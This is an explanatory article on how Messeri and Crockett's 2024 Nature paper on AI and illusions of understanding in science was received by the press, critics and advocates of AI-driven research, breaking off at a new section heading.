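# How Messeri and Crockett's Nature paper on AI and illusions of understanding was received

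## What did the paper argue?

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett, appeared in the journal *Nature* in March 2024. It is a Perspective, a peer-reviewed article that argues a position and need not report new data. Messeri and Crockett warn that as scientists hand more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), they could produce more while understanding less. Their main worry is that people who use AI tools may fall for an "illusion of understanding", the belief that one understands something better than one does. Many others had already raised concerns about the mistakes the tools make. *Nature* ran an editorial alongside the article, and writers have since cited it in debates about "AI scientists", systems meant to carry out most or all of a research project, from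 hypothesis to written paper.

Messeri works at Yale and studies how expert communities create new fields, and has written books on outer space and virtual reality. Crockett is a professor of psychology at Princeton whose lab has used machine learning to analyse public discourse on social media (Crockett, 2026, *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*).

### How the paper came about

Messeri and Crockett wrote their paper in response to two kinds of claim. One came from Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023). In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, they used machine learning to estimate how likely each of 14,126 psychology papers was to replicate, meaning that a repeat of the study would give the same result. Nobody could rerun that many studies, so a reliable shortcut would have been very useful. But they trained the model on the texts of only 388 papers whose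 findings other researchers had already tried to replicate.

Crockett and Messeri, with Xuechunzi Bai, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, disputed the claim in *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023), a letter to the same journal, *PNAS*. Kapoor and Narayanan explained the objections for a wider audience in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). They argued that the sample was tiny and that the 14,000 papers came from very different journals and subfields. Even a small shift in the data can make such a model much less accurate. The model also relied on surface features of the text, so authors who learned which wording scored well could use it without making their research any sounder.

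In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023), Mottelson and Kontogiorgos independently found duplicate entries in the training data and predictions that varied with the style of a paper's language. Wu, Yang and Uzzi answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023). Kapoor and Narayanan, who were party to the dispute, thought the reply missed the substance of their points.

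Claims then appeared that language models could replace the people psychologists study. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judge the morality of 464 short scenarios, such as yelling at a server or stealing a parking space. Its ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote" and thought language models would probably never fully replace human participants. Still, one company was already offering synthetic participants for studies. In *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, a Scientific American interview with Messeri and Crockett, Messeri says that claims of this sort persuaded them both that they had to write something.

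### Four visions of AI in science

To see how widespread such hopes were, Messeri and Crockett reviewed papers, manuscripts, conference proceedings and books, about 100 in all according to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*. They sorted the hopes they found into four "visions", one for each stage of research.

The Oracle digests the scientific literature and suggests hypotheses. Messeri and Crockett quote a computer scientist who predicted a "tireless" Oracle in a future where machines do most of the reading. The Surrogate stands in for data or participants, as GPT-3.5 did in the morality study. The Quant analyses data too large or complex for people, and biologists were already using such tools to label the functions of proteins. The Arbiter judges research by reviewing papers or, like the disputed *PNAS* model, by predicting which findings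 will replicate. Each vision creates demand for the others. Surrogates produce datasets so large that only Quants can analyse them, and the resulting papers need Arbiters to judge them and Oracles to summarise them.

Messeri and Crockett drew the four visions from published proposals and did not survey working scientists. The visions therefore show what some enthusiasts hoped for by 2023, but not how many of their colleagues shared the hope or used the tools. Messeri acknowledged this to Scientific American, saying that people were exploring and proposing such uses, "not necessarily" carrying them out "in a successful or clean way".

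### From trust to monoculture

Messeri and Crockett start from the fact that nobody can know everything. People rely on what cognitive scientists call communities of knowledge, groups whose members draw on one another's expertise, and this works only as long as they trust the right sources. Messeri and Crockett argue that AI tools are entering scientific communities promoted as superhuman partners or assistants that never tire, cherry-pick the literature or favour a friend's paper. Scientific research also fits the conditions under which people are more inclined to trust AI. In experiments, they trust it more when a task seems objective, when it calls for deliberation rather than intuition, and when human bias would be unwelcome. Heavy workloads and difficult tasks increase that trust further.

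Trust then makes scientists vulnerable to illusions of understanding. People like simple, broad and quantitative explanations, which AI tools seem to offer. But feeling that one understands something is an unreliable sign of understanding it. The best-known error is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how fully they can explain something, for example because a model predicts it well.

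Messeri and Crockett then extend the argument from individual scientists to science as a whole. If AI tools let scientists publish faster and more cheaply, work that suits the tools will spread. They compare the result to a monoculture in farming, where growing a single crop is efficient but leaves the field vulnerable to pests. They expect two kinds. In a "monoculture of knowing", the questions and methods that suit AI tools dominate, and these tend to be quantitative and predictive. In a "monoculture of knowers", one standpoint dominates the diverse ones that human scientists bring from their training, careers and social backgrounds. AI tools have a standpoint too, in their view, because they carry the assumptions of their developers and their training data.

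Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists would fail to notice and correct these monocultures because each one comes with an illusion that hides it. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are exploring all testable hypotheses when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Under the illusion of objectivity, they believe that an AI tool has no standpoint, or that it represents every standpoint. Both beliefs are easy to hold when many new findings keep appearing. Messeri and Crockett call all of this "epistemic risk", the risk of forming false beliefs.

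### One model, three illusions

A figure in the article illustrates the illusion of explanatory depth with a scientist who uses a Quant to predict an unspecified phenomenon, X, with 97% accuracy and concludes that they understand X. If X were moral judgment, for example, the model might predict how people will rate written scenarios like those given to GPT-3.5.

A model's predictions may be accurate and still explain little. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) compares this to a digital clock, which predicts where an analogue clock's hands will be but works by a quite different mechanism. The same essay describes Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million human responses from 160 psychology studies. Centaur closely predicted people's responses in experiments it had not been trained on, but it also rated cutting off an elder's beard to shame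 him as morally equivalent to cutting it off to shave him. A psychologist who looked only at Centaur's accuracy might think they had the beginnings of a theory of moral judgment.

Researchers can use a highly accurate model without mistaking prediction for understanding. Altmejd and colleagues (2019), who built an earlier model of the Arbiter type in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, wrote: "We aim to predict replicability, not understand its causes." Researchers who keep that distinction in mind are under no illusion, but a model's accuracy can't show whether scientists usually do so.

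If the laboratory then builds a research programme on its model, it will run thousands of studies that use written scenarios and numerical ratings, because the model needs them. Finding out whether the same people would step in if they saw a theft would take staff, rooms and months. In Yale's announcement of the paper, *Doing more but learning less* (Cummings 2024), Crockett predicted that, with Surrogates, experiments that measure physical behaviour or face-to-face interaction could become unpopular because they are slower and cost more. After a few years the laboratory would have an illusion of exploratory breadth, believing that it had covered moral judgment when it had covered only ratings of written scenarios.

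The illusion of objectivity arises when the laboratory reports the model's output as what "people" think. Dillion and colleagues had themselves warned that GPT models overrepresent the views of liberal, richer and highly educated Americans, and that language models cannot represent people whose cultures are missing from the training data, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. Crockett and Messeri's *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (2025) later addressed this problem, warning that researchers who simulate participants may think their findings apply more widely than they do.

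### What rested on evidence in 2024

Messeri and Crockett cite experiments to support their psychological claims. In one, online participants who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. In several others, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook their access to information for knowledge of their own. Students who answered test questions with help from AI also overestimated what they knew.

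These participants were mostly not scientists working on their own subject. Messeri and Crockett infer that scientists are prone to the same errors, which is plausible, but they list whether expertise in a field protects against illusions of understanding in that field as a question for future research. If it protects strongly, the argument is somewhat weaker for scientists working on their own subject, the case that matters most.

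Their closest evidence from scientific practice is a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. Leakage occurs when a model is trained on information it should not have had, often from the data meant to test it, which makes the model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage affected at least 294 studies across 17 fields. When they corrected for it in research on predicting civil wars, complex machine-learning models did no better than older statistical methods. This shows that scientists can be too impressed by a model's performance. The failure is somewhat different from the 97% example, because leakage makes the accuracy figure wrong, while the scientist in the example may have a correct figure and conclude too much from it.

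Messeri and Crockett were forecasting the monocultures, and they cited a precedent from social science. As online studies became popular, self-report questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour because they are easy to put online. They also cite a mathematical model in which many companies make worse decisions overall when they rely on the same algorithm, even though it is accurate for each company alone, and studies in which diverse teams solved problems better or produced more influential research. None of this evidence directly shows AI narrowing a science. Measurements of that, like those discussed in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, came later.

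### The claims that later disputes turn on

Messeri and Crockett write that the risks will probably persist as AI becomes more sophisticated, and "may even be amplified" as the tools become more convincingly human-like. In their view, fixing hallucinations (the false statements that language models produce) would not help, because the problem is whom scientists trust and which questions they choose to pursue. Scientists would also have less reason to doubt a tool that made fewer visible mistakes.

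The claim that these concerns will outlast current AI is more convincing for some of the illusions than for others. A better tool could make researchers even keener on the questions it handles well, so the worry about monocultures of knowing would still apply after much technical progress. But the illusion of exploratory breadth depends on there being hypotheses that can be tested, but not with AI, and progress might leave fewer of them. Likewise, a model that gave correct causal explanations could deepen the understanding of a scientist who worked through them. Crockett still held to the claim in 2026, writing that AI will surely change but that this doesn't mean that "current insights have an expiration date". Messeri and Crockett were slightly more cautious on one point in 2024, when they asked whether experiments on people's trust in AI might go out of date.

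Messeri and Crockett do not oppose all use of AI in science, though critics who read only the abstract could easily miss this. "We're not arguing that scientists shouldn't use AI tools," Messeri says in Cummings, and Crockett told Ars Technica, in *Producing more but understanding less*, that AI is "genuinely useful in my research". The article says the risks may be low for routine tasks, such as composing emails, and for tasks within a scientist's own expertise, such as writing code they could have written themselves given enough time. In those tasks within their expertise, scientists can tell when the output is wrong.

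Competent use of AI protects individual scientists more than it protects their field. Messeri and Crockett reason that even if a thousand scientists each used AI only for work they fully understood, the extra productivity could still pull their discipline towards the questions that AI handles best. When Scientific American asked whether it would be an overstatement to call AI, at worst, an existential threat to human scientific knowledge production, Crockett said it would not.

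## How did Nature and the science press present it?

*Nature* backed the paper in an unsigned editorial, *Why scientists trust AI too much* (2024), printed on 14 March, a week after the Perspective. The editors called the Perspective "a timely and disturbing warning" about what science could lose if researchers took up AI without thinking hard about the hazards. This was strong praise, but not an independent verdict, since *Nature* had chosen to publish the paper. The praise was also a little awkward for the journal, because Messeri and Crockett took some of the hopes they question from a review of AI in scientific discovery that *Nature* had published the year before.

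### What the editors picked out

Several writers seem to have met the argument through the editorial. HealthExec, a news site for healthcare executives, warned that the paper was behind a paywall and took its list of the three illusions from the editors' summary. Inside Angle's *AI talk*, written by a blogger for the health software business of the manufacturer 3M, began by recommending the editorial. Huxley's *AI TRAPS AND ILLUSIONS*, an article in an online almanac of philosophy, art and science, even lists the editorial as the "original research".

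Two of the editors' descriptions, as HealthExec quotes them, differ from the paper's. The editors described the illusion of explanatory depth as mistaking another person's knowledge, or an algorithm's, for one's own. People do make that mistake, but Messeri and Crockett's scientist with the 97% accurate model makes a different one. Someone who read only the editors' version could easily think the warning was about relying on chatbots and didn't apply to their own statistical models. Messeri and Crockett were partly responsible for the simplification, since Messeri gave Scientific American much the same definition.

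The editors described the illusion of exploratory breadth as research becoming "skewed" towards whatever AI systems can test. Social scientists, for example, might favour behaviour that an AI can simulate over anything that requires a body. Messeri and Crockett call that skew a monoculture of knowing, and the illusion is scientists' failure to notice it. The editors' description leaves out this failure, so a reader could reasonably reply that scientists will see the skew and correct it, which Messeri and Crockett doubt.

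The editorial probably covered all four visions too. HealthExec and Huxley both list them as Oracle, Arbiter, Quant, Surrogate, which is not the paper's order, so they were presumably following the same source. HealthExec also credits Messeri and Crockett with a phrase about tools that "survey the scientific literature more exhaustively than people can", but it does not appear in the Perspective and is most likely the editors'.

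The editors asked everyone in science to treat the use of AI as "a choice with risks and benefits", and as neither inevitable nor a cure-all. Huxley reports that Messeri and Crockett advise researchers to work out which of the four visions their planned use of AI belongs to, so that they know which traps to expect, and to limit what they use it for. Huxley also credits them with advising universities, funders and journals to take the pitfalls into account. The Perspective has only the advice to researchers and recommends almost nothing to funders or journals, so the rest may well come from the editorial. If so, the editorial's request was mild, and Crockett soon made a stronger one.

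### The authors in their own words

Yale's press release, which Phys.org carried on 8 March, stayed close to the paper. Cummings explained both monocultures and wrote that "some future AI approaches" could narrow research, without claiming that AI was already doing so. Messeri hoped the paper would give scientists "a vocabulary" for discussing the risks. The release also covered the argument about who does science at length. Messeri called the objective observer a myth, and Crockett said that replacing diverse standpoints with AI tools would undo progress towards including more perspectives in science.

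Jennifer Ouellette's interview for Ars Technica took its title from the paper's best-known line, about producing more while understanding less.

Lauren Leffer's interview for Scientific American, printed in June 2024 as "The Risks of Trusting AI", went furthest beyond the paper. Leffer opened by describing how computer scientists had put ChatGPT through the Milgram experiment, in which people believe they are giving a stranger electric shocks on an authority's orders. Of the simulated participants, 75% went to 300 volts or more. Leffer then mentioned the familiar complaints about hallucinations, bias and data centres' energy use, and turned to a less obvious danger, the authority people grant to machines.

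When Leffer asked for remedies, Messeri wanted scientists to be open about who pays for AI and who benefits from it, because universities and publishers were forming partnerships with AI companies. Crockett wanted funders, editors and universities to support a varied portfolio of research, and said they might have to "consciously protect resources" for work that AI cannot address. Asked what that work was, Crockett said AI could not, "as of right now", think like a human, so it could not address research on human thought and behaviour. Crockett also named qualitative research.

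That answer is much broader than anything in the paper. Messeri and Crockett had written only that questions which need attention to subjectivity and nuance would gain less from AI and might be pushed aside. Crockett also uses machine learning to study human behaviour, and had said earlier in the same interview that it lets scientists ask new questions. Perhaps Crockett meant that AI cannot stand in for the people being studied. A funder who took the answer literally would have to protect funding for all of psychology, while one who followed the paper would protect something more like interviews and fieldwork. Basing protection on what AI can't do is also risky, because AI may become able to do more. The argument about monocultures doesn't depend on those limits, and holds as long as AI makes some kinds of research much cheaper than others.

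Crockett's agreement that "existential threat" was no overstatement goes beyond the paper too. The phrase was Leffer's, and Crockett's only explanation was that science stood "at a crossroads" over what counts as knowledge. In the Perspective, Messeri and Crockett warn of "a phase of scientific enquiry", which could end. Messeri closed the interview more hopefully, saying that press coverage makes AI's course look preordained, but people direct science and technology. Talk of inevitability, Messeri said, comes from "mistaking the desire by some for a prophecy for all". The Perspective ends similarly, with Messeri and Crockett reminding scientists that they have a say.

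Messeri and Crockett spoke at greater length to Bender and Hanna (2024), in *Science Is a Human Endeavor*, an episode of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. Emily M. Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, use this podcast to mock exaggerated claims about AI. Their main target was the Nobel Turing Challenge, a call to build AI scientists that can make Nobel-worthy discoveries by 2050. Hiroaki Kitano, who runs Sony's AI company, set out the challenge in a 2021 journal article, and in 2023 he spoke at a US National Academies workshop on AI as an "autonomous researcher".

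Messeri found it stunning that one article could lead to such a workshop so quickly. By then, Messeri argued, even a session on ethics took the idea of an AI scientist for granted. This is a good example of the social process the paper describes, in which institutions start to support a vision before many people have asked whether it is a good one. Messeri admitted, though, that internet searches couldn't show how the idea had got from the article to the workshop, and that finding out would take fieldwork.

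Messeri and Crockett also gave their clearest statement of what they were not claiming in their conversation with Bender and Hanna. When Bender summed up that AI science was bad for science and scientists, Crockett directed the criticism at "narratives about AI" instead. Crockett said some tools were obviously useful, but worried that industry-driven stories were pressuring scientists to adopt AI before they had time to learn its limits. Messeri added a fear that isn't in the paper: if a scientist's job becomes minding an AI, fewer young people may want it, and scientists may lose their trained intuition for where to look.

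### From narrowing to trust

Press coverage emphasized the word "trust". Scientific American put "Too Much Trust in AI" in its headline. In a one-sentence summary, *New research outlines the risk of relying on AI in science* (2024), the local television station NBC Connecticut told viewers that scientists should see AI as a tool and not as a trusted partner. Huxley's headline said that scientists "urge not to trust artificial intelligence" at all.

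Except for Huxley's, these descriptions fairly describe part of the paper. Messeri and Crockett spend a whole section on why scientists trust AI, and they object to treating it as a partner. But their argument begins with trust and ends with a whole discipline studying fewer kinds of question. A scientist who trusts a tool too much can start checking its output, but checking does not prevent this narrowing, which Messeri and Crockett expect even among competent users.

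In the trade press, HealthExec told researchers to resist the "very human impulse to over-delegate tasks to algorithms", treating the problem as one of personal discipline. Inside Angle explained the paper's farming metaphor, but advised keeping a human in control of the technology, or "human-in-the-top". A laboratory could follow both pieces of advice and still drop every project that AI can't speed up.

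Harvey's *AI and unintended consequences*, an item in the Yale Alumni Magazine, presented the paper better in less space. Harvey also wrote of relying "too much" on AI, but quoted Messeri on a "narrowing of the kinds of science being done" and reported Messeri's worry that institutions would overinvest in AI and neglect qualitative work. Messeri wanted scientists to ask whether they should use AI, not only whether they can.

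| Outlet | The narrowing of science | The authors' acceptance of some AI use | People quoted on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings | Both monocultures | Stated | The authors |
| Scientific American | Both monocultures | Stated | The authors |
| Harvey | Yes, without the term | Stated | Messeri |
| HealthExec | Only in the editors' summary | Only the editors' mention of benefits | The authors and *Nature*'s editors |
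| Inside Angle | The farming metaphor | Not stated | The authors |
| Huxley | Yes, without the term | Implied by advice to limit use | Nobody |

Every writer who had spoken to Messeri or Crockett included the caveat that they do not oppose AI in science. Crockett told Scientific American that scepticism "doesn't require being a hater of AI in science", and Harvey reported that Messeri expects many exciting discoveries from it. Most writers who worked from the editorial left the caveat out.

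Coverage was less accurate about the four visions being hopes, not current practice. Cummings made this clear, as did Messeri in the Scientific American interview, but Inside Angle presented the visions as ways in which scientists already use AI. The same post described the Surrogate as a means of extracting data from experiments, although it is meant to replace some of them. None of the six outlets in the table mentioned that Messeri and Crockett had left open whether expertise protects scientists from these illusions, which was probably the most useful caveat for readers deciding how much to worry.

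### No outside scientists

None of the six quoted an independent scientist on the paper. This is normal for a press release or an alumni magazine, and an interview leaves little room for third parties. Inside Angle cited Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, but only for examples of machine-written text in research papers.

Bender and Hanna were independent of Messeri and Crockett but agreed with them from the start, and had invited them for what the episode's description calls a "takedown" of hype. Hanna read out criticism from materials scientists, but they were criticizing Google DeepMind, which had announced 2.2 million proposed compounds as new materials. One of the scientists said nobody has time to go through that many and decide which are useful.

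Messeri and Crockett also took part in a discussion of generative AI and science communication in *Nature Human Behaviour*, a sister journal of *Nature*. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-director speaks to AI and impact on science communication* (2024), the journal consulted six experts, including the lab's co-director, Aylin Caliskan. She saw ways for generative AI to help but worried that it is no substitute for true science. Her concern is broadly similar to the one in Messeri and Crockett's paper, but it is about a different subject.

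Leffer's question about an existential threat was the closest any of the six outlets came to pressing the authors. None of the outlets carried a reply from the researchers whose proposals the paper criticised, such as Kitano or Dillion and colleagues.

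## What have critics and advocates of AI-driven science answered?

Few people have argued directly against Messeri and Crockett's paper. The clearest rebuttal is a newsletter post by Suzi Travis, written within weeks of the paper's publication. Advocates of AI in science have mostly discussed AI in science generally, and one of the most senior, James Manyika of Google, cites the paper as a caution. A livelier argument about "illusions of understanding" began in 2026, but it was about a different article.

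### Measuring the narrowing

In 2024, Messeri and Crockett had no direct evidence that AI was narrowing any science, so critics could fairly have called their paper speculative. That was the easiest objection to make, but no prominent critic seems to have built a rebuttal on it. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, has since provided some direct evidence. The study, which *Nature* published in January 2026, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao, Xu and colleagues did not present it as a test of Messeri and Crockett's paper, which is not among the 51 references in their main text.

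To find the papers that used AI, Hao and colleagues trained the language model BERT to recognise them from their titles and abstracts. Twelve experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers, with three judging each one. The model scored 0.875 against their labels on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

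To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a second language model to turn each paper into 768 numbers, which serve as coordinates in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random from each discipline, then measured the distance from each group's average position to its farthest paper, which they called its "knowledge extent". Over 1,000 such draws, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. AI papers clustered in areas with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity or funding priority made almost no difference.

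Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same original paper cite one another. The share of pairs linked by a citation was 22% lower when the original paper used AI. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work on the same popular problem without building on one another's work.

But they also found that the papers citing an AI paper span a slightly wider range of topics, by 3.46%, than those citing other papers. Researchers who work on scattered subjects have less reason to cite one another, so some of the missing engagement may come from AI methods spreading to distant topics. Gao and Wang (2023), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, had already found a compatible pattern in 74.6 million publications up to 2019. In most disciplines, papers that mentioned AI terms drew more citations from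 other disciplines than papers that did not.

Hao and colleagues write in the abstract of their *Nature* study that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied by 4.63%, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They compared AI papers with an equal number of other papers, but did not compare science with what it would have been without AI. If the AI papers, less than 1% of the total, added to other research rather than replacing it, science as a whole may not have narrowed at all. The 4.63% figure also depends on the single farthest paper in each sample, although a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics, pointed the same way.

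The study is also observational, so it can't establish causation. Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those in large, well-funded laboratories may be more likely both to use it and to publish a lot. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they write that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between AI adoption and scientific impact. The effect on breadth is uncertain too, since subjects with plenty of data might have attracted many scientists anyway. The study misses any use of AI that a title and abstract don't mention, and it leaves out psychology and the other social sciences, where AI Surrogates would replace human participants.

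Even if AI caused all of the narrowing, that would be evidence of a monoculture of knowing, not of the illusion that is supposed to hide it. The illusion of exploratory breadth is a mistaken belief, and scientists can narrow their work without holding it. A geologist may pick a data-rich problem because AI handles it well and the paper will help their career, while knowing which problems they are leaving aside. Papers and citations would look the same either way. To find out whether scientists are deceived, researchers would have to ask them which questions their tools can't address and compare the answers with the questions their field has dropped.

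### Rivals and reformers

In *AI Will Not Kill Science*, Travis agrees with much of Messeri and Crockett's account of the problem. Travis imagines an ecologist, Hazel, whose model predicts caribou migration with 97% accuracy and who wrongly concludes that caribou migration is now almost fully understood. But Travis argues that Hazel has rivals, and that science corrects itself because scientists compete and look for flaws in one another's work.

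Travis's evidence is psychology's replication crisis of the early 2010s, when researchers repeated classic experiments and often failed to get the same results. Psychologists responded by using larger samples and better statistics, and by publishing their plans before collecting data. Some journals agreed to accept studies based on the plan alone. Some researchers built careers on replications and reform, while editors at prestigious journals no longer wanted work from those who kept using the old methods. Travis expects the same to happen to scientists who rely too heavily on AI.

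This is a good answer to Hazel's mistake. The model is based on a few dozen herds in one region, so a rival can test it on other herds and show where it fails. Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of leakage corrected an error this way, but only after the error had spread to many fields.

It is a weaker answer to monocultures. Psychologists discovered their replication crisis because repeated experiments gave different results, but neglecting a question doesn't produce a failed result that would alert anyone. Every ecologist could study migration with models like Hazel's, and every finding could replicate, but the results wouldn't show that nobody was watching how a herd behaves when a calf dies. Critics who use the same tools will probably overlook the same questions.

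Travis also relies on scientists' ambition to drive the correction. In psychology, ambitious researchers had reason to support reform once the leading journals demanded stricter methods. The figures from Hao and colleagues suggest that ambitious scientists now have reason to use AI. James Evans, a sociologist who co-wrote the study, runs a project on the problem, and the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* warns that "without deliberate intervention" local incentives will probably keep scientists optimising what they already know. The university's summary of the study suggests rewarding research where data are scarce.

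Psychology's reforms were deliberate interventions too, so Evans and Travis may not disagree much. Both views depend on somebody noticing the problem first, which Messeri and Crockett doubt will happen. Travis has some support on this point, because within two years of Messeri and Crockett's warning, Hao and colleagues looked for narrowing, used AI tools to detect it, and published the result in Nature.

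Part of Travis's case is weaker now. Travis was writing about the AI of early 2024, whose limitations were "glaringly obvious" to anyone who spent time with it. Today's models make fewer obvious mistakes, so rivals have less to attack.

### Dividing up the understanding

Devezer and Buzbas (2026), in *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, argue along the lines that there is nothing wrong with the fact that no scientist understands more than a small part of science. They are responding to Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, not to Messeri and Crockett. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil's 2026 essay, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argues that scientists frequently overestimate how well they understand the systems they study.

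Devezer and Buzbas object that the essay mistakes the limits of individuals for failures of the whole system, when many people share the work of science. They also defend simplified models and competing theories as normal parts of science rather than admissions of failure. Yu (2026), replying to the same essay, would reserve the word "illusion" for people who are unaware of a gap in their understanding, because scientists who know their understanding is incomplete "are not deceived". *All illusions are wrong, but some are useful* argues nearly the opposite, that theory cannot exist without illusion and that illusion becomes a problem only when scientists grow complacent.

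Most of this criticism does not apply to Messeri and Crockett, because they start from the division of labour and the illusions they describe already meet Yu's condition. But the complaint about individuals and systems applies to them too. The experiments they cite tested individuals, and a scientist who overestimates how well they understand a model does little harm if a colleague understands it properly. Individual illusions become a failure of science only if colleagues cannot make up for them.

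One point of dispute is how much an AI tool is like a colleague. A biologist who can't follow a statistician's calculations can ask for an explanation, or ask another statistician. In a debate in *PNAS* (Binz et al., 2025), Schulz and colleagues argue that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with a human collaborator. Bender and colleagues disagree, saying that people often misuse and overhype language models, and prefer specialised tools that are easier to interpret. The debaters submitted their piece in February 2024, shortly before Messeri and Crockett's paper appeared, so it didn't start as a reply to it.

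If Schulz and colleagues are right, relying on AI is just more division of labour, and scientists already have ways of deciding which collaborators to trust. The comparison with human collaborators seems weakest when a whole field relies on the same few models. If a thousand biologists consult a thousand statisticians, some will get bad advice, but the mistakes will vary, and the biologists will notice them when the advice conflicts.

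### Machines that help people understand

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues argued in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), which Messeri and Crockett cite, that machines can add to understanding. They use a test from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose consequences they can recognise in broad terms without exact calculations. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, does not directly provide new understanding by this test, however accurate it is. The scientist with the 97% accurate model also fails the test, unless they can say roughly what X will do in new conditions without running the model.

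Krenn and colleagues describe three ways in which machines might contribute. A "computational microscope" shows scientists what they can't observe directly. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein, for example, revealed new functions for the sugar molecules attached to it. A "resource of inspiration" turns up something odd that people then explain. A search for the crystal structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where the researchers had expected dense NH₃. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a familiar process in acid-base chemistry, and can now apply the idea to other materials under pressure without a simulation. An "agent of understanding" would do the generalising itself, but Krenn and colleagues found no example of one.

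People still do the understanding in the first two roles, so Messeri and Crockett could accept both. Some of the examples came from dozens of scientists' accounts of their own discoveries, which show that machines can help but not how often they mislead. Krenn and colleagues also count any advanced computation, including conventional simulations without machine learning.

Advocates can draw a different argument from psychology, that some narrowing would benefit a science. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, point to a database of psychological tests that contains more than 38,000 "constructs", the traits and states that tests are supposed to measure. Researchers have used many of them only once or twice. Language models can compare the wording of questionnaires to find constructs that overlap, and in one demonstration researchers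 cut a set of personality constructs by about 75%. With so many constructs, psychology could lose some variety and psychologists might well understand more. But Wulff and Mata warn that cutting constructs this way could entrench the dominant frameworks, and that making theories easier to formalise could produce more weak theories that look mathematical. They also concede that predictive success does not necessarily mean understanding.

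The most direct challenge to either author on this point is to their later article, *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*. *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* calls their critique "correct but incomplete" because the critique treats language models only as replacements for participants. The same models could make it cheaper to study a wider range of real people, as long as researchers check the results against human data. The distinction is sensible and fits Messeri and Crockett's acceptance of some AI use. It helps least with historical populations, one of the reply's own examples, because researchers can't recruit people from the past to check a model against.

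Advocates closer to the AI industry are more optimistic. In *A new golden age of discovery*, a Google DeepMind essay for science policymakers and research funders, Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) discuss the "most commonly-cited risks" of AI in science, including risks to creativity and reliability, and argue that AI can be net beneficial in each area. The risk to creativity is close to Messeri and Crockett's worry about monocultures. Musslick (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, is more guarded, and considers what automation should achieve as well as what it can achieve. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, complains that companies, funders and policymakers treat AI as a "magic accelerant" when they should be asking what slows science down.

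Manyika (2026) does engage with the paper by name in *Introductory Notes*. He oversees research at Google and edited an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on AI and science, and he invited Crockett to contribute to it. He cites the 2024 paper for the danger that scientists will overestimate their understanding because a language model gave them a plausible, fluent or confident answer, and for the risk of monocultures. Messeri and Crockett's warning about overestimated understanding is broader, since it also covers models that produce no text.

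Manyika also concedes more than one might expect from an advocate. He asks whether AI's successes are better predictions, greater scale and speed, truly novel discoveries or new understanding, and judges that most so far are of the first two kinds, adding "for now?". He also accepts Hao and colleagues' finding, and blames the narrowing mostly on current AI, which steers research towards subjects with plenty of data.

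Manyika hopes that AI could eventually widen the search. He cites work by the cognitive scientist Marina Dubova and colleagues, in which agents that designed experiments to test theories did worse than agents that explored at random. He infers that AI may be most valuable for exploring areas that human theories and habits lead scientists to ignore. This is the advocates' best reply to the fear of monocultures, because it would make AI a source of variety. But scientists have so far mostly applied AI to data-rich subjects, which suggests that they would need a reason to use it this way.

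Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work and co-wrote its 2024 essay, expects scientists to go from solving puzzles to being "architects of profound questions". People would then still choose the questions, which is the part of science that Messeri and Crockett worry about most, but they would still be tempted to ask only what AI can answer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Validation would establish which ideas are right, but a laboratory could confirm an idea without anyone there knowing why it is true.

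## How has it been cited in debates about AI scientists and automated research?

Writers on automated research tend to cite Messeri and Crockett in a sentence or two, as a known risk, before turning to the problem they want to discuss. Some cite the warning as a reason to check AI-written work, while others distinguish it from a related problem or extend it to a different one. It is also part of the background to a dispute about whether people need to understand what machines discover.

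### A reason for safeguards

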